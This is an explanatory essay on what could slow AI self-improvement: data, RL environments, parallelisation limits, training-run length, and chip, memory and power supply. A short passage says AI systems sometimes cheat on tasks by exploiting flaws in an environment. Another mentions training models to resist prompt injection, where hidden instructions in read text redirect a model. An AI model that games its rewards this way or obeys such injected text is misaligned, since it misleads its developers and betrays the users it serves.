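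The second problem is that AI may lack training data about its own discoveries. Today's models understand the Transformer because they learned from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few papers by AI would not be enough for a model that needs many examples, so AI might be worse at using its new methods than the old ones. AI could write a large and varied set of examples itself, but developers would have to pay for that, which they don't have to do today.

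Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each slows every step by about the same proportion. Suppose successive doublings of software would otherwise take 4, 3 and 2.25 months. If data problems made each 50% longer, they would take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

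This depends on the penalty staying the same. If it started at 50% and the time for each step then grew by a further third relative to the original schedule, every doubling would take six months and the acceleration would disappear. The penalty could well grow, because more capable models need practice on longer tasks. A task that takes a week of experiments gives one result a week, however clever the agent is. The penalty could also shrink, because better sample efficiency would let a model learn more from each result. Forethought gives reasons to expect the penalty to stay roughly constant but does not measure it.

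Data quality also affects the estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Forethought thinks much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, some past gains relied on a supply of human expertise that AI will eventually exhaust, and r may be lower during the loop than the historical figures suggest. But in many areas the best training data is already close to the level of human experts. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, which Forethought considers plausible, the effect on r is probably small.

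Researchers can use the same data in every experiment, so running ten times as many experiments doesn't require ten times as much data. In this respect, data limits AI self-improvement less than chips do.

### Paying experts to build practice tasks

Reinforcement learning needs an environment, a simulated setting where a model can act and receive a score. A coding environment might contain a broken program, the tools to repair it and a set of hidden tests. The model tries many repairs, and training makes it more likely to repeat the actions that led to passing repairs.

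AI companies still buy much of the knowledge that goes into such material. OpenAI's Project Mercury has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought also cites Scale AI, a data supplier that has moved from casual online workers to qualified specialists, and Mechanize, a start-up that turns real software into difficult environments.

Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has grown over the past two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. That total covers all kinds of data, so spending on environments is smaller. Companies also make their own data, which by some guesses uses about 20% of their compute. That would have been about $1.8 billion of OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending in 2025.

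These purchases show that AI can't yet replace outside experts cheaply in every field. They are weaker evidence of a limit on AI research, because an AI company doesn't need bankers to improve a training algorithm. It already employs leading AI researchers and can record their work. The wish to sell AI to banks, law firms and other businesses better explains much of the spending.

Companies also can't hire unlimited experts, however much they spend. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The work needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that only so many are available to hire. He warned that "you'll just produce slop" if companies try to expand too fast.

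AI can already help build environments for checkable tasks. For example, it can write many mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers a program can verify. Forethought argues that this could continue beyond human level, because setting a hard challenge and checking the answer is easier than solving it. AI companies can also watch where their models fail at real AI research and build practice tasks around those failures.

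Choosing what to reward is the harder part. In Anthropic's experiment with a team of Claude agents, people still wrote the scoring rules. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, so a model may learn to exploit a flaw in an environment instead of learning the intended skill. An AI that overlooks the flaw when it builds the environment may also overlook it when it reviews the results. A researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* described a model's ability to evaluate its own answers as a similar threshold for self-improvement.

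McIntyre's account suggests that AI hasn't crossed this threshold for the most specialised environments, although he sells human expertise and so benefits if it is scarce. A company could test this by training one copy of a model on environments built by AI and another on the same number built by experts, then comparing them on real research tasks that neither set covered. If the copies did equally well, outside experts would no longer limit that kind of work.

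### Work that can't happen all at once

A company with enough chips can test a hundred ideas in the time it takes to test one, unless each test depends on the result of the one before. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion have neglected this constraint.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No team of engineers, however large, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. Standard economic models allow for some waste when many people work at once, but they assume that a large enough team could make progress at any speed.

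Trammell instead limits research effort to the smaller of two quantities:

effective research effort = min(research inputs, parallelisation ceiling)

The ceiling is the amount of labour, chips and other inputs that researchers can use productively at the same time, and inputs above it add nothing. It depends on tools for dividing work and for sharing and combining results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

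Whether the loop keeps accelerating then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Forethought's toy model can illustrate this. In its accelerating version, the first doubling of software takes two months, and each further doubling needs 50% more work than the last. The table assumes researchers have already reached the ceiling when the loop starts.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
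|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 75% | 7.5 months |
| 1.6-fold | 94% | 15 months |
| 1.5-fold | 100% | 20 months |
| 1.2-fold | 125% | 5.5 years |

The first three rows are the cases Trammell describes. If the ceiling keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast holds. If it rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates later. If it only matches that difficulty, automation may speed up progress, but the pace then stays constant. In the last row, the ceiling rises so slowly that progress slows.

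The figures in the table are invented, and Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how fast the real ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, and measuring how far each team gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work, and how much teams gain from better coordination tools.

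Two things limit how fast AI research can go. First, many computations have to wait for earlier ones. Companies can't avoid this by trying every possible model at once, because even if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion models to try. Second, researchers have to coordinate, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from one another's results.

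AIs can coordinate better than people in some ways. A new copy starts with everything the original knows, while a new employee may need months of training. Trammell therefore expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply at first. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to make future copies more varied, and smarter copies could speed up research even if adding more copies did not.

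His argument casts doubt on one influential calculation. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if no other bottleneck emerged, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Their average value for λ, which measures how the pace of research responds to more researchers, is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster. This implies that a second team of the same size would add more than the first, which seems unlikely because some of their work is bound to overlap. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the growth of compute over the same years may have led them to overestimate the returns to research.

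### How long a model takes to train

Each step of a training run adjusts the model starting from the result of the previous step, so the steps have to run in order. More chips can share the work within each step, but only up to a point. Chan and colleagues say that frontier runs can take three months or more.

Epoch AI found, based on 38 language models, that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029, when runs would last about 8.6 months. Working back from May 2027 at the same rate gives roughly seven months for a run in autumn 2026. This figure is extrapolated from a 2025 analysis, and a company that retrains an existing model could need much less time.

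The 8.6-month limit is economic. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late and use better algorithms and chips. If it trains for T years, the effective compute it gets is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

Here g is the annual rate at which algorithms and chips improve, on a logarithmic scale. The best choice of T is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. On these estimates, g is 1.4 and the best T is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

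The formula also shows that shortening a run reduces effective compute less than one might expect. A three-month run gives the company about two-thirds of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that finishes on the same day, because it starts later and can use newer methods. If AI made software progress ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month. Each model would get much less raw computing power, but AI self-improvement would spend less time waiting for training runs to finish.

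### How many generations fit into a year

If each model has to finish training before it can help design the next, three-month training runs allow at most four generations a year. Companies can release more models than that by training several at once, but a model that starts training before its predecessor is finished can't be designed with that predecessor's help.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the time one trip round the loop takes the "generation time", and he thinks such forecasts neglect it. Chan and colleagues leave it out of their calculation, so every software improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In their equation, software doubles nine times in about 17 months, and the ninth doubling takes two weeks. The table gives a rough recalculation in which the AI researchers improve only when a new model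 is ready. Everything else stays the same, including the doubtful value of λ.

| Time between models | Time for nine doublings of software |
|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| 1 month | 21 months |
| 3 months | 27 months |
| 6 months | 36 months |

A three-month gap between models adds ten months but doesn't stop the acceleration. The first new model is 1.4 times as good as its predecessor, and the ninth is 3.5 times as good. Outsiders would see fewer, larger jumps, which might leave them less time to react to each one.

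The table probably exaggerates the delay, because not every improvement has to wait for a new model. Code that runs an existing model with less compute can give a company more AI researchers the same day, and so can better software for coordinating them. But the table leaves out the time a company needs to test a model before using it.

### Ways to avoid a long run

Researchers can look for improvements using small training runs as proxies for larger ones. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes a training program, trains a tiny language model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model's score improves. The agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes. Together they cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, and they also worked on a model twice as deep.

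Run one after another, 700 five-minute attempts take 58 hours, whereas 700 three-month attempts would take 175 years. Proxy runs therefore make the search for ideas much faster, provided the results carry over to large models. A model twice as deep is still far from the frontier. Proxy runs also don't shorten the final run that uses the ideas.

Stopping bad runs early has a similar limitation. If a researcher can tell after a week that a three-month run will fail, she saves nearly three months and a lot of computing power, but a run that is going well still takes the full three months. Some methods also look worse at first and overtake the alternatives later, so a company that stops runs too early will discard some of its best ideas.

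Continued training does more to shorten the loop. A company can repeatedly improve a finished model with reinforcement learning or new data, without starting over. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long runs, along with more efficient training that reaches the same ability sooner, but they consider it unclear how far either can go. A company can apply a new reinforcement learning method directly to an existing model, but it would usually have to train a new model from scratch to replace the Transformer, so the biggest discoveries would face the longest delays.

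### Experiments outside the computer

Progress can slow when part of the improvement loop happens outside the computer, as with driverless cars. AlphaZero could play, score and learn from its games as fast as its chips allowed, so it learned chess in four hours. Developers of driverless cars can speed up the learning and the simulated driving in the same way, but a test on a real road lasts as long as the journey. They also have to limit what an unproven car may do, in case it hurts someone. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that this slowed every round of improvement, and the work has taken decades.

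Medicine has some of the longest waits. Transformer suggests that AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which drugs slow ageing. If designing such a drug took five years and AI cut that to a day, the project would take 60 years instead of 65. AI could save more time by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts how people will age, but researchers would first have to show that the sign is reliable.

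None of this has to slow a software-only loop, because an AI that improves training algorithms doesn't need cells, patients or roads. Slow experiments would delay many of the benefits of more capable AI, and some of its dangers, without delaying the AI itself. A company could develop many generations of models while the first drug those models designed was still in trials.

The delays may slow defences more than threats. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

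## Chips and electricity

Even a self-improvement loop that changes only software needs chips to run on. An AI company can use a better algorithm within days of finding it, but the chips to run it come from factories that take years to build.

### From the factory to the experiment

Factories print many AI chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and it can't make enough of them. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that on an October call with investors, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still saw a large gap between supply and demand. He couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding but customers kept asking for more. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a transcript of the call, reports that TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects capacity for its newest process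 to more than double in 2027.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix of South Korea had 58% of the HBM market in early 2026. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expects the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). In an interview quoted in TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026), he predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history.

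Memory makers gain when buyers expect a shortage, so Kwak's forecast needs outside support. Contracts and prices provide some. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026). That chip isn't HBM, but manufacturers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM, which takes up more wafer capacity. Other forecasters expect relief sooner. UBS, a bank, expects the shortage to last until at least the second quarter of 2028, and the head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese memory company, expects balance in the second half of that year at the earliest. A shortage until 2028 is therefore fairly well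 supported, but the forecast for the two years after that depends mostly on statements from SK Hynix and its parent group.

Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. The newsletter *Sold Out* (aicentral, 2026) reports that TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips was fully booked through the end of 2026.

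Finished chips need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, considers power the largest physical limit on AI's growth, according to 鉅亨網's *SemiAnalysis ：記憶體價格仍有2-3倍上修空間、CPO大規模部署延至2029年*. Disputes over rules and costs have stalled improvements to the grid, so data centres are building their own power plants. Patel expects on-site generators, including gas turbines and converted truck engines, to meet half of the new demand over the next few years.

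The table gives lead times from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the July call, Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

| Step | Time to add capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Factory for leading chips | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to raise output | TSMC |
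| New generation of chip technology | 5–7 years from development to high volume | TSMC |
| Extra memory wafers | At least 4–5 years | Tom's Hardware |
| HBM packaging plant | About 20 months of construction, for one SK Hynix plant | Tom's Hardware |
| Data centre | 2–3 years | International Energy Agency |
| New power transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies | International Energy Agency |

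A finished chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one determines how many chips AI companies get. At the end of 2026 that part is probably memory, given the rise in prices and the long wait for more wafers.

Processors and packaging may be nearly as scarce as memory, even if prices suggest a larger difference. Wei told investors that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers might not survive it. The company instead divides its limited output among customers, so processors could be in severe shortage without a large rise in price.

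Electricity is less likely to be the limit for the industry as a whole. If many finished chips were waiting for power, data-centre companies would have little reason to bid up the price of memory. TSMC also sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and Wei reported in October that the results were good. He was reassuring investors, but TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, since it would lose future orders if its chips ended up in storage. A company can still lack power at a particular site.

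### How fast the supply grows

Despite the shortages, the supply of AI computing has grown fast. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's total had risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. The largest one needed about 300 megawatts by March 2025.

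Electricity use by data centres has grown much more slowly, because most of them don't run AI and newer chips do more work with the same energy. The International Energy Agency put their consumption at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, an increase of 15% a year.

Spending may no longer rise fast enough to sustain the growth in computing. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will invest about $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027, an increase of 35%. If each dollar also buys 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, the rate Epoch AI has estimated, these companies would add about 1.8 times as much computing in 2027 as in 2026. A total stock that has grown 3.3-fold a year would then grow about 2.3-fold in 2027, and would only double the year after if both rates held. This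 rough calculation assumes that no chips wear out and that chips take up a constant share of investment. Expensive memory could make the true growth lower.

### A fixed stock and a growing one

With the manufacturing elasticity of about 0.7 and equal weights, a fixed stock of chips limits research to 5.7 times today's pace. If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, that limit rises to 13 times today's pace after one year and 30 times after two.

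AI companies already rely on growth in compute to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Once a weak self-improvement loop settles into a steady pace, that pace is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so a slowdown in compute growth from 3.3-fold to 2.3-fold a year would make software progress about 30% slower. Hardware would speed up progress only if the supply of compute grew faster than its past trend.

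How much the growth helps also depends on how long the loop lasts. At 2.3-fold a year, the stock increases by 7% in a month, by about a third in four months and 12-fold in three years. An intelligence explosion would have to run almost entirely on existing chips if it took four months, but could use many new ones if it took three years.

If AI became able to do all AI research in early 2027, it would have little effect on the supply of chips for several years. At TSMC's usual speed, a factory started then would reach full output between 2030 and 2032. Until then, most new chips would come from factories that were already planned.

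### Getting more research from existing chips

An AI company that can't wait for new chip factories can shift chips from serving customers to research. Tom's Hardware estimates that about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending already goes to training, research and internal use. Moving the rest to research would increase that compute at most 1.5-fold, and Anthropic would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

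Companies can also rent chips from one another. The aicentral newsletter reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for access to 110,000 Nvidia chips, and that Google couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. Such deals let one company's supply of chips grow faster than the world's total, but only by leaving fewer for others.

Better software would help everyone get more out of their chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are developed further. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster. (A kernel is a small program that carries out one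 operation on a chip.) Gemini's overall training time fell by only 1%, which suggests that this kernel had taken up about 5% of that time.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the faster kernel is an example of AI helping to train its successors. But a 1% gain is far too small to sustain a self-improvement loop. More recent gains are larger, such as the 11% saving by Karpathy's agent and Claude's 52-fold speedup, but they come from much smaller systems.

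The next table compares these savings with a stock of chips that grows 2.3-fold a year.

| Change | Equivalent growth in the stock of chips |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule (0.7% of computing recovered) | 3 days |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel (1% less training time) | 4 days |
| Karpathy's agent, if its 11% saving applied to all work | 7 weeks |
| All of Anthropic's remaining compute moved to research | 6 months |

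A company would need about 120 savings the size of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule each year to match that growth. Such savings would also run out, because no kernel can make a chip exceed its maximum speed. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model used 38–43% of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed. Perfect kernels and scheduling could have made that training at most 2.3 to 2.6 times faster, which is roughly the gain a year of new chips would provide.

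Training algorithms have more room to improve because better ones reduce the amount of arithmetic required. Estimates of their progress start at about threefold a year, far more than anyone has shown from kernels and scheduling. Efficient kernels are still useful because researchers can use them immediately, and they reduce the chip time needed for both experiments and final training runs.

### Buying more when there is little to buy

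Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. This loop depends on how much hardware a dollar can buy. When factories are full, higher spending mostly raises prices. TeamGroup's chief executive warned that some customers may struggle to get memory in 2027 even if they are willing to pay. Tadepalli's assumption that a company can buy more compute at a constant price is therefore hard to defend for the next few years.

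Higher bids do draw some capacity away from other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%. Something similar is happening in memory. In February the research firm Gartner projected that higher memory prices would make personal computers more expensive and reduce their shipments by more than 10% in 2026.

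This source of extra chips is also limited. If TSMC devoted all its capacity to high-performance computing chips, its output of them would rise only about 1.5-fold. The real gain would probably be smaller, because this estimate uses revenue as a measure of capacity and leaves out the cost of converting factories. TSMC is already converting equipment from an older process to the one used for many current AI chips.

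### Better chips and more factories

In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that get more computing from each wafer or unit of electricity. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that software and chip design together could produce accelerating progress even if software alone could not. A new design doesn't necessarily need a new factory. If AI found a design that did twice as much arithmetic with the same silicon, existing factories could double the computing capacity they produce without making more wafers.

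So far AI has made only modest contributions to chip design. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future version of Google's AI chip, but the design software that engineers already use found the same saving at a later stage. More arithmetic capacity is also of limited use while memory is scarce. A chip design or algorithm that needed less memory for each calculation might now be more useful than a faster processor.

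Demand for memory depends partly on how companies use AI. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it is working on, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. Patel says models that reason at length need much more of this storage, and he sees them as a main cause of the shortage. AI systems that do long research tasks would probably need a lot of it too, so running more of them could leave less memory for experiments, even with enough processors for both. Better algorithms could offset this by reducing the memory that models need, as multi-query attention did for large models.

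Improvements in the manufacturing process are slower. TSMC's next major process, A14, should need 25–30% less power than its newest one at the same speed, which means 1.3 to 1.4 times as many operations per unit of energy. TSMC plans to start volume production in 2028, about three years after its current process reached that stage. AI could find improvements faster, but TSMC would still have to test them on real wafers and adapt its factories.

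The chip-production loop takes longest, and Forethought expects AI to automate it last. South Korea's plans show how slowly new factories add to supply. The government wants to double the country's capacity for making memory chips within five years, with SK Hynix and Samsung each due to invest about $266 billion. Even that amounts to growth of only 15% a year. AI's use of memory can grow faster for a while, as manufacturers divert wafers from phones and computers and fit more memory on each wafer. New factories will matter much more once there is little left to divert.

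### How far away the physical limits are

Neither chips nor power plants can improve forever. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, bases its limit for chips on the energy each operation needs. Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule. The note cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as efficient.

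The more distant limit follows from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes that a simple operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, because two numbers go in and only one comes out, and a little more information is lost in between. A chip could then do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times as many as today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow even more.

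Forethought makes a similar estimate for the number of chips. It thinks AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply by around 3,000 times. Together, these increases would allow AI chips to use 300,000 times as much energy as they did when Forethought wrote.

If these estimates are even roughly right, physics won't stop AI self-improvement soon, but they don't show how fast it will go. Reaching the ceiling would take a three-million-fold gain in efficiency, which is about 21 or 22 doublings. Epoch AI has found that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate the gain would take 44 years. If efficiency doubled every three months, it would take a little over five years.

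Forethought acknowledges that regulation or diminishing returns could also slow progress long before it reaches the ceiling. A nearer limit would be more informative. For instance, if no replacement for current chips is practical, the chip-design loop can double energy efficiency fewer than eight times.

### Do builders and equipment makers set the pace?

One objection to all three loops is that the physical world limits how fast they can run, whatever AI can invent. Wei supports this view, repeating that there are "no shortcuts" to building a factory and raising its output. TSMC says its equipment suppliers are stretched. Kwak says SK Hynix needs sites with enough land, electricity, water and skilled workers. More thinking doesn't directly provide any of these, and the International Energy Agency's figure of four to eight years for a power line suggests that even a well-understood project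 can be slow.

Some of the lead time is spent on thinking, however. While a factory raises its output, engineers have to find out why some chips fail and adjust the process. Suppose a factory takes two and a half years to build and another year and a half to reach full output. If AI made the second stage ten times shorter and better planning cut construction time by a quarter, the total would fall from four years to about two. These savings are hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that AI can achieve them.

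Companies have also found ways around some delays. On-site generators let a data centre open before the grid is ready, although they need fuel and permits. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona factory slightly, from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter. It is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project led by Elon Musk.

Chipmakers' caution also limits how fast supply grows. Wei checks his customers' forecasts because their total exceeds what he believes the market will buy. A factory takes years to repay its cost, so a chipmaker can lose a lot of money if it builds for demand that never arrives. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak despite record profits, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC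 says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said chipmakers would quickly feel the effects if AI companies slowed the development of new models.

This kind of delay is easier to remove than a shortage of land or equipment. AI companies can commit years in advance to buying chips, as SK Hynix's customers have done, or help pay for the factories. Clear evidence that AI was speeding up its own development might persuade chipmakers to build much more, but the extra chips would still arrive years later.

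The reply is therefore strongest for the first few years of a loop and weaker after that. If AI halved the usual lead time, a factory begun in early 2027 could reach full output in early 2029 instead of 2031. The two years saved would matter a great deal to a loop that depended on new hardware, but a software-only loop that kept compounding might have ended before the factory opened.
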